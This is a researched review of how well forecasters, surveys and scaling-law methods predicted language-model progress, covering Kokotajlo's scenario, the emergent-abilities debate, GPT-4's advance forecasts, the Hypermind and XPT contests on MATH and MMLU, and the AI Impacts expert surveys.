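*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions from the story's first three years and judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The printed totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Accuracy fell from 7 right out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grader thought that the technical predictions had done better than the social ones and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated models' abilities. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world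 in 2026* (Collier, 2026) is an interview in which Kokotajlo reviews his own hits and misses for the later years.

| Year in the story | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right |
| 2024 | The hype fades and the number of chatbot users grows more slowly | Wrong |
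| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Partly right, in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful work across the economy | Right |
| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |

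The story's most impressive technical prediction was that developers would get models to write "notes-to-self" and work for longer before answering. This is close to what became chain of thought and, later, software that runs several AI agents together. In the story, the notes work poorly in 2024, and by 2025 running models for longer has become more important than making them bigger. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so the timing was nearly right. Kokotajlo wrongly expected developers to create agents by training language models on games. They mostly used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

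He told Collier that he had extended the trend in model size, drawing partly on work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and had then asked himself what people could do with the technology and what the obvious next step would be. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His method combined extrapolation with reasoning about how the models could be used, and required no theory of what happens inside them.

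The gradings deserve some caution. The 2025 grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader counted "We don't see anything substantially bigger" among the story's most impressive predictions for 2024, but Collier points out that companies did train some bigger models that year. The story also has no probabilities to score, and people probably remember it because it did well and forget similar stories that did worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* uses the record to introduce Kokotajlo's next scenario, which predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Progress on the quantities it forecast ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

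### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that a model's loss is predictable while its specific abilities often are not. Five of them, including Kaplan, had also worked on the scaling laws. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. They compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day's.

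Apart from GPT-3's arithmetic, Ganguli and colleagues' main examples were exams and programming. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on the multiple-choice exams of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The share of a Google model's programs that solved the given problem hardly rose as the model grew a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when it next doubled in size. Ganguli and colleagues added that some abilities stay unknown even after training, because nobody has yet tried an input that brings them out. Scaling curves can't forecast these abilities, because nobody has thought to measure them.

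In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call these jumps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. They conclude that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. They list more than twenty, including chain-of-thought prompting, which did not beat ordinary prompting on mathematics problems until models had roughly 100 billion parameters.

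Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, gave a reasonable technical explanation for one of its failures, but greater scale later proved enough without the design change they proposed. On Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. They suggested that the cause might be the model's design or its training objective, since GPT-3 reads text in one direction and predicts the next token, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design, and its largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance. A two-directional model might have managed the task at a smaller size.

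The size at which an ability appears varies between models, however. On MMLU, GPT-3 rose clearly above chance at 175 billion parameters, Gopher at 280 billion and Chinchilla at 70 billion. Wei and colleagues also describe a kind of training on written instructions that made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and models of about 100 billion better. Within months, other researchers got the same benefit from much smaller models with a different design, so the size in the first result was not a minimum.

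### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

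| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the second, the chance per token less than doubles, but the score becomes about nineteen times higher. A small test makes the effect stronger. With a chance of 0.30 per token, the model gets only about one answer in 400 completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and appear to have learned nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many reported jumps became smooth curves when they gave partial credit or used larger tests. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by scoring them harshly.

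Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks where small models scored near zero or chance, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving. But they noted that harsh scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to pick from given options.

Redrawing a curve after the large model exists is much easier than forecasting it from the small ones. Even in the five-token example, a forecaster who predicts 0.90 per token and could be off by 0.05 either way has to allow for a final score anywhere from 44% to 77%. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, nonetheless concluded that if the improvement is really smooth, researchers could have seen the new abilities coming. It drew this conclusion under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

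Multiple-choice scores are harder still to predict, because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a 40% probability gets the question wrong if another option has 45%, but gets it right if the others have 20% each. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) shows how a smooth measure can mislead. For example, one model might always give the first of four options 100%, while another always gives each option 25%. The Brier score, where lower is better, averages 1.5 for the first model and 0.75 for the second when summed over the four options. This difference would look like progress, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

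Du and colleagues also report that a tipping point on MMLU and on a Chinese set of exams remained under continuous measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random numbers used in training. On sums of unfamiliar lengths, the models' results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. This makes forecasting harder because a developer can seldom afford to train a very large model more than once, and an average over many runs would not show which cluster that one model will fall into. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that the jumps "evaporate" under a different measure, citing counterexamples such as naming chemical elements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported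 cases.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the more practical objection that researchers may find the right smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. People also usually care about the harsh measure. A program that is nearly correct often doesn't run, and researchers can't tell from a smooth rise in the probability of each token when a model will start writing programs that work.

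Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that a score of zero can hide real progress, so a zero does not prove inability. But they did not show that the abilities were predictable in advance. In 2024 Schaeffer co-wrote *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), that paper's answer was that accuracy, which depends only on the model's top choice, weakens the link between loss and score.

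### Forecasts made before GPT-4 was finished

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best evidence that a measure that changes smoothly with scale can be forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute to forecast GPT-4's loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The forecast used the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is compute and c is a floor below which the loss cannot fall. GPT-4's final loss was close to the forecast.

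OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write programs, using a set of short Python problems called HumanEval. It let each smaller model attempt a problem many times and recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that worked. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always score zero on an ordinary test, but 0.1% is a number that researchers can extrapolate. They averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and fitted a power law:

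−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where α and k are positive constants. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and it describes the forecast for the third-easiest group as very accurate and most of the others as almost as good. The main miss was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI forecast a useful skill from much smaller models, which refutes the strong claim that scaling curves predict nothing except loss. But the case was favourable, because OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method needs every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once, so it could forecast a skill that small models already showed occasionally, but not one that they lacked entirely. OpenAI published the predictions only with the results, showed the curve for one group of problems, and gave no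 error figures. It reported no advance forecast for its most publicised result, a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

OpenAI also gave an example where extending the trend would have been badly wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) presents the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Other researchers had recently found a similar reversal. Anyone who had attributed the decline to a permanent flaw in larger models would also have predicted the wrong direction.

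### From compute to benchmark scores

OpenAI could compare models it had trained in the same way, but outsiders have to work with whatever models companies release. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto therefore looked for a relationship between compute and scores across existing models from different families (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). Other researchers forecast scores in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then the score from loss.

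The second step, predicting task performance from loss, is less reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites evidence that models with identical loss can differ substantially on actual tasks. In translation, the loss can keep falling while the translations get worse by standard measures.

Such forecasts become less reliable as the gap in compute between the small models and the target model grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) held out the results of the model trained with the most compute and tried to predict its pass rate from models trained with less. The forecasts were useful when those models came within about a factor of 100 of its compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI had predicted HumanEval pass rates across a factor of 1,000 in compute,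 but on problems it had chosen because the small models could sometimes solve them.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can substantially change a model's scores even when pretraining compute stays the same. Training models on the test tasks, or on similar ones, can make scores look more predictable by removing differences in how well each model was prepared. But developers' training practices change from year to year, so a curve fitted to one year's models may not fit the next year's. Reasoning models were an extreme case, because a curve fitted to pretraining compute before late 2024 included neither their reinforcement learning nor the extra compute they use when answering.

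## 2021 to 2025: the forecasting contests on exam and mathematics benchmarks

While some researchers fitted curves to benchmark scores, others asked people to forecast the scores and paid them for accuracy. The two main contests began in 2021 and 2022, and both included the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Because the forecasters gave probabilities in advance, their forecasts are easier to judge than a critic's remark about what models will never do.

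### MATH and MMLU

MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A model has to produce each answer itself rather than choose from options, so guessing rarely succeeds. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams in 57 subjects. The computer scientists Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt created both benchmarks with colleagues.

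The best score on MATH in March 2021 was 6.9%, according to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). GPT-3 had already scored 43.9% on MMLU with a few worked examples in its prompt. In the 2021 paper that introduced MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that making models bigger would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning if the trend continued, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

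### The first contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Entrants predicted the best score that any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, the group chose Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video, and a version of the image set CIFAR-10 in which an attacker alters each image slightly to make the system mislabel it.

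| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

The forecasters had considered even a score of 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Both language results fell outside their 90% credible intervals. If the intervals had been the right width and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But misses tend to occur together, so these two are weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 5% figure implies.

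The forecasters overestimated progress only on the benchmark of altered pictures. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because resistance to attack, a safety property, had improved more slowly than expected, while abilities had improved faster than expected. One benchmark over one year is weak evidence for that contrast, and the forecast was off by only a little. Still, the result shows that the forecasters were not pessimistic about everything in AI.

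In 2021, forecasters predicted that scores on MATH would rise from about 13% in 2022 to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, who knew the benchmarks well, had expected slower progress. He wrote that the 2025 figure was a big surprise, and doubted that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He also thought that most machine-learning researchers expected slower progress than he did, but nobody had recorded their forecasts, so this remains an impression. In this case, the generalist forecasters came closer to the actual results than at least one leading expert.

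### Whether the forecasters were just bad at it

Several features of the contest could have produced poor forecasts. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, divided among four yearly questions and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website limited how widely people could spread their probabilities on some questions, which may have forced them to look more confident than they were. Forecasters who usually work on elections and wars may not have known enough about AI.

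Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published predictions for the same questions, roughly estimated how much the website's limits had affected his forecasts. He thought there was a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. They used software without those limits. They gave about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the 50.3% that Google's Minerva model reached in 2022. Low pay, poor software and lack of interest cannot explain that forecast.

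A better objection is that Minerva's result came just before the deadline. If Google had published it just after, the 2022 forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters would still have been too low the following year, because their original figure for June 2023 was 21% and the best score by then was 69.6%. The MMLU result came from DeepMind's Chinchilla, published in March 2022, so it did not depend on a last-minute paper.

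When the contest opened, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. One reader of the results suggested that they might have done better by looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought that even a score of 80% on MATH deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted to working this out after the event.

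### How Minerva got half of the problems right

Minerva's score also tests the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that scale would not be enough. Google made Minerva by training its PaLM model further on mathematical web pages and papers. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Google had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. This majority vote works because wrong answers tend to differ, while correct solutions all reach the same answer.

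Voting raised the score by almost 17 points, while making the model 8.7 times larger, from 62 to 540 billion parameters, raised it by only 7. Judging by the figures in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, the smaller version must have scored about 43% with voting, six times the best score of the previous year, although it was only about a third of the size of GPT-3.

Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore largely right about scale, and right that other methods would be needed too, though these were fairly simple and arrived within sixteen months. They did not estimate how soon anyone would find such methods or how much the methods would help, so a forecaster could have accepted their argument and still been badly wrong about the date.

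### A forecast with its reasoning written down

In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He published his reasoning along with the numbers, including a list of possible improvements to Minerva and the points each might add. This makes the forecast unusually informative, because readers can check whether an accurate number came from sound reasoning.

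The group began with majority voting. Given 256 attempts per problem, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva produced at least one correct solution on at least 68% of problems, 25 points more than it scored with majority voting. A perfect method of choosing among the attempts could therefore raise the score by as much as 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8.

Steinhardt next considered the balance between model size and training data. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla implied that Google had trained PaLM on too little text for its size, and that training it on enough would improve its performance as much as making it four times larger. Since an 8.7-fold increase in size had added 7 points, a fourfold increase should add a little over 4. He was unsure whether anyone would pay to train such a model.

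Calculation errors made up about 30% of Minerva's mistakes, or 15 points, and looked easy to fix. More training on mathematical text looked less promising, because the group estimated that Minerva had already used most of the relevant material on arXiv, but they guessed that longer training might still add 5 points.

Steinhardt's median estimate was a total gain of 21 points, to 71%, if a large organisation made a serious attempt. He also made a separate estimate by extending the trend in scores. At the recent pace of 2.9 points a month, the best score would reach 85.1% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which again gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, based partly on how often laboratories had published major language models since 2019. Finally, he raised his median to 73% because forecasters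 on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had a median of 74%.

The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast. It came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further for mathematics. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* compared the list of expected improvements with what had probably produced the gain:

| Source of improvement | Gain expected in 2022 (points) | Contribution estimated in 2023 (points) |
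|---|---|---|
| A better way of choosing among attempts than voting | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of size and data | 4, if someone did it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if someone did it | 5 |
| Better collection and splitting of text | Small | Not estimated |
| More pretraining data | Not on the list | 2 |

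The improvement that Steinhardt expected to be largest added nothing to the official score. OpenAI found a better way than voting to choose among attempts, worth about 10 points, but had trained that system on data that the contest rules excluded. Steinhardt was right that the method would work and roughly right about the size of the gain. If the rules had allowed it, the result would have been close to 80% and the forecast would have been too low.

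The chain-of-thought gain was within the expected range but came from a different technique. Steinhardt had been thinking mainly of better ways to prompt a finished model. OpenAI had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions, kept those that reached the right answer and trained the model on them. OpenAI did this to make the solutions easier to read, but Steinhardt thought the training had probably also improved accuracy.

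Steinhardt expected the amount of mathematical training text to rise, but it fell. OpenAI used 1.5 billion tokens, compared with Minerva's 26 billion, although GPT-4 may have seen more mathematics during pretraining. Steinhardt had not considered that the next record-holder might be worse than Minerva in some respect, and he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Both were simple oversights about how people build models, even though he was an expert and had just spent an hour on the question with a research group.

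The figures in the right-hand column are only Steinhardt's estimates, because OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-4 for outsiders to measure these contributions. The estimate of 4 points for balancing size and data is the same as in the 2022 forecast, which makes the agreement in that row nearly automatic. The 8 points for chain of thought match the gain other researchers had obtained with a similar technique on GSM8K, an easier set of word problems. The estimates add up to 18 points, while the actual rise was 19.3 points, from 50.3% to 69.6%.

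In hindsight, the list was a fairly good guide to where improvements would come from. Its individual numbers were much less reliable, and the total came out right partly because errors in different rows cancelled out. Steinhardt himself judged the reasoning "good but not great".

### The same exercise for MMLU

Steinhardt's best technical observation was that a model combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would score about 74.2% on MMLU without any new invention. Chinchilla held the record with 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects. These made up 19 of the 57 subjects, so the combined model would gain about 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points. For this reason, Steinhardt argued in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% for June 2023 was too low. Another Google model, Flan-PaLM, had already reached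 75.2% by October 2022.

Steinhardt started from 74.2% and added 5 points for other likely improvements, giving 79.2%. He also extended the trend from 74.2% at three-quarters of its earlier pace, which gave 85%. He settled on 83%, then lowered it to 82% to allow for an 18% chance that no leading new language model would appear.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile of his forecast. As he had expected, most of the gain came from general improvements to language models rather than work aimed at MMLU. But GPT-4 did not use chain of thought for this result, or look up information, which he had thought 20% likely to matter. He had slightly underestimated how much of the gain would come from scale.

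The median forecasts can be compared with the two simple baselines, no change and a continuing trend. For MMLU, the trend baseline is Chinchilla's score plus twelve months of gains at Steinhardt's estimated pace of 1.2 points a month.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3 | 67.5 |
| Trend at full pace | 85.1 | 81.9 |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1 | 72.5 |
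| Steinhardt's median | 73 | 82 |
| Result | 69.6 | 86.4 |

Steinhardt did far better than both baselines on MATH, but on MMLU his median was almost identical to the trend. The estimates from his list of improvements were also no more accurate than his own trend estimates. Both methods gave 71% for MATH, and for MMLU the trend estimate of 85% was closer to the actual result than the list's 79.2%. The 85% estimate relied partly on technical knowledge, because it started from the combined score of Chinchilla and Minerva. Without that starting point, the slowed-down trend would have given about 78%.

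The technical analysis was most useful for ruling out forecasts that were too low. It showed that existing methods could score above Hypermind's median, which someone looking only at the record scores would have missed. It was less useful for predicting how far above that median the next model would score.

### Who did best in the second year

*AI forecasting two years in* ranks the Metaculus crowd about level with Steinhardt, perhaps slightly ahead. The two forecasts were not independent, because Steinhardt had seen the crowd's figures and adjusted his MATH forecast towards them, which made his forecast slightly worse.

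Hypermind's forecasters came last, even though they had until 14 August and could have read Steinhardt's published forecasts. Their MATH forecast was reasonable, and Steinhardt thought it better than his own because its range was narrower and still contained the result. Their MMLU forecast was far off for the second year in a row. One contestant commented that Hypermind displayed the current record next to each question, which may have drawn less-informed forecasters towards that figure.

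The same contestant had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some people in the industry therefore already knew an answer that others were trying to predict. An insider's forecast may be accurate because of this kind of access, in which case it is weak evidence that understanding the models helps.

Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's contests from 2021 to 2023 as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. That is fair for the first year, but in the second, Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH, and both he and the Metaculus crowd were well calibrated. Steinhardt acknowledges that two results are too few to show lasting skill, but the forecasters did appear to have learned from badly underestimating progress the year before.

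### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger contest compared experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these numbers the other way round, but 89 superforecasters completed the survey that preceded the tournament.)

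Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts individually and in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better. For questions that would take decades to resolve, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

Participants forecast benchmark scores for 2024 and 2030. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that in the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. They had not foreseen Minerva, which appeared as participants were submitting their first forecasts. The AI experts' early forecasts were much higher, possibly because more of them had seen Minerva's result in time. In a later explanation, one participant cited the Hypermind contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

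By the final stage, the AI experts had a median of 80% for MATH in 2024, close to Steinhardt's 80.7%. Their 95th percentile was 95%, while his was 97.5%. In August 2023, with another year of results to go on, the Metaculus crowd gave these probabilities that the 2024 score would be above each group's 95th percentile:

| Group | MATH (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25 | 50 |
| AI experts | 15 | 30 |

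All four figures should have been about 5%, so both groups seemed to have set their 95th percentiles too low, especially the superforecasters. Steinhardt's own 95th percentile for MATH had a 7% chance of being too low. He attributed this to more practice with calibration, since his median was almost the same as the AI experts'.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. One of the benchmarks, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

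| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | AI experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, an advantage of about 1.0 per question on the log score. But the experts also gave every outcome less than an even chance, and olympiad gold less than one in ten, so their forecasts were still not good. The figures for the three benchmarks depend on how the institute turned a range of possible scores into a single outcome, so they are more useful for comparing the groups than for judging either one alone.

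The small number of experts is another reason for caution. Hadshar reports that only five to nine AI experts answered some of the AI questions, compared with about thirty superforecasters. The four outcomes also share a cause, the general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

The experts may have done better because they understood the models, or because people who work on a technology tend to expect it to progress faster. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that AI experts generally expected models to reach capability milestones somewhat sooner than other participants did. In climate technology, the same optimism made experts less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts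 also predicted almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high.

### Why the overall result was a tie

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Most of the questions were not about AI, so the result does not show that superforecasters and experts were equally good at forecasting language models.

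The same caution applies to the institute's finding that individual forecasters did not beat the no-change and trend rules. These rules are hard to beat on questions about whether a rare disaster will happen within two years, or about quantities that change slowly, and the institute says many of the 38 questions were of these kinds. But a forecaster who assumed that MATH scores would stay at their summer 2022 level would have been wrong by 19 points within a year.

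The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that over four months of argument neither side materially changed the other's views, despite rewards for persuasive explanations. The teams' arguments for slow progress included the possibility that scaling laws would fail and that developers would run out of training data. Some participants also pointed to the poor record of past AI predictions and to what they saw as an optimistic bias on Metaculus. In Steinhardt's comparison for 2023, however, the Metaculus crowd did as well as anyone on MATH and MMLU.

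### The tournament's longer forecasts

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The AI experts gave 9%, although only five of them answered. Both groups also forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

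The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Their short-term accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between their long-term forecasts.

Some of the long-term forecasts were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, AI experts gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. When asked about the same growth by 2100, with no mention of AI, they gave 5%, even though the later deadline could only make the growth more likely. The superforecasters were also inconsistent, but less so, giving 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

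## 2022 to 2024: researchers and critics before and after ChatGPT

Most AI researchers did not take part in the forecasting contests, but many answered surveys. The research group AI Impacts ran large surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. Critics made predictions in interviews, essays and bets, usually without probabilities.

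### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when each of 32 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. They put each task to between 24 and 52 of the respondents.

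One of the language tasks was to write a school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism checks, on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution. Another was to write readable Python code for a simple method such as quicksort, which sorts a list, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples. Others were to answer easily googled questions better than an expert who could also use the internet.

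Some respondents gave the year by which a task would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the rest gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 25 or 50 years. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares forecasts from 2016 and 2022 with the years in which he judges that AI achieved each task. The 2016 forecast dates he uses match the answers of people asked for a year, while Grace and colleagues combined both groups' answers. The table gives the year by which each task had a 50% chance of being feasible under each method.

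| Task | 2016, people asked for a year | 2016, both groups | 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code for quicksort | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| School history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Short factual questions | 2021 | 2023 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |

The 2016 respondents were too cautious about code and open-ended questions, however the survey worded the question. Their accuracy on the essay depends on the wording. Alexander was amazed that they had picked exactly the right year, but the combined forecast was three years late.

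The respondents were too optimistic about robots and games. They expected that in about five and a half years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, and that in three years AI would beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*. Neither had happened by 2023. Alexander found that *Angry Birds* was the only task whose result fell outside the respondents' 90% interval.

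Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* graded all 32 tasks as of February 2023. The grader judged that 10 had been achieved, compared with the roughly 9 that respondents had expected, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if all the forecast timelines had been 1.5 times longer (0.26) or 1.5 times shorter (0.29), so the respondents were about right on the overall pace of progress.

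The respondents were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that did happen, would also have scored about 0.21. This makes the respondents' score look less impressive, although nobody could have known that share in advance and the grader's rounding of the forecasts counted against them.

A history teacher gave ChatGPT's essay on whaling a 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. The grader did not count the essay as achieved, but later thought that GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably met the standard.

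### The forecasts of 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the 738 researchers who took part did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine of the tasks happened earlier than they expected, eight of them outside their 90% intervals, and none happened later. In his table for 2016, he marks two further tasks as already achieved, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, so the record could be even worse.

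Several of these forecasts were about things AI had already done. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players, and in 2021 models could write quicksort, but the respondents dated these achievements to 2027 and 2025. Being asked to forecast something that had already happened may have confused people. ChatGPT provides a fairer test, because Alexander's judges ruled that it was the first system to achieve five of the tasks. In summer 2022 these were a few months away, but the respondents' forecasts ranged from four to ten years.

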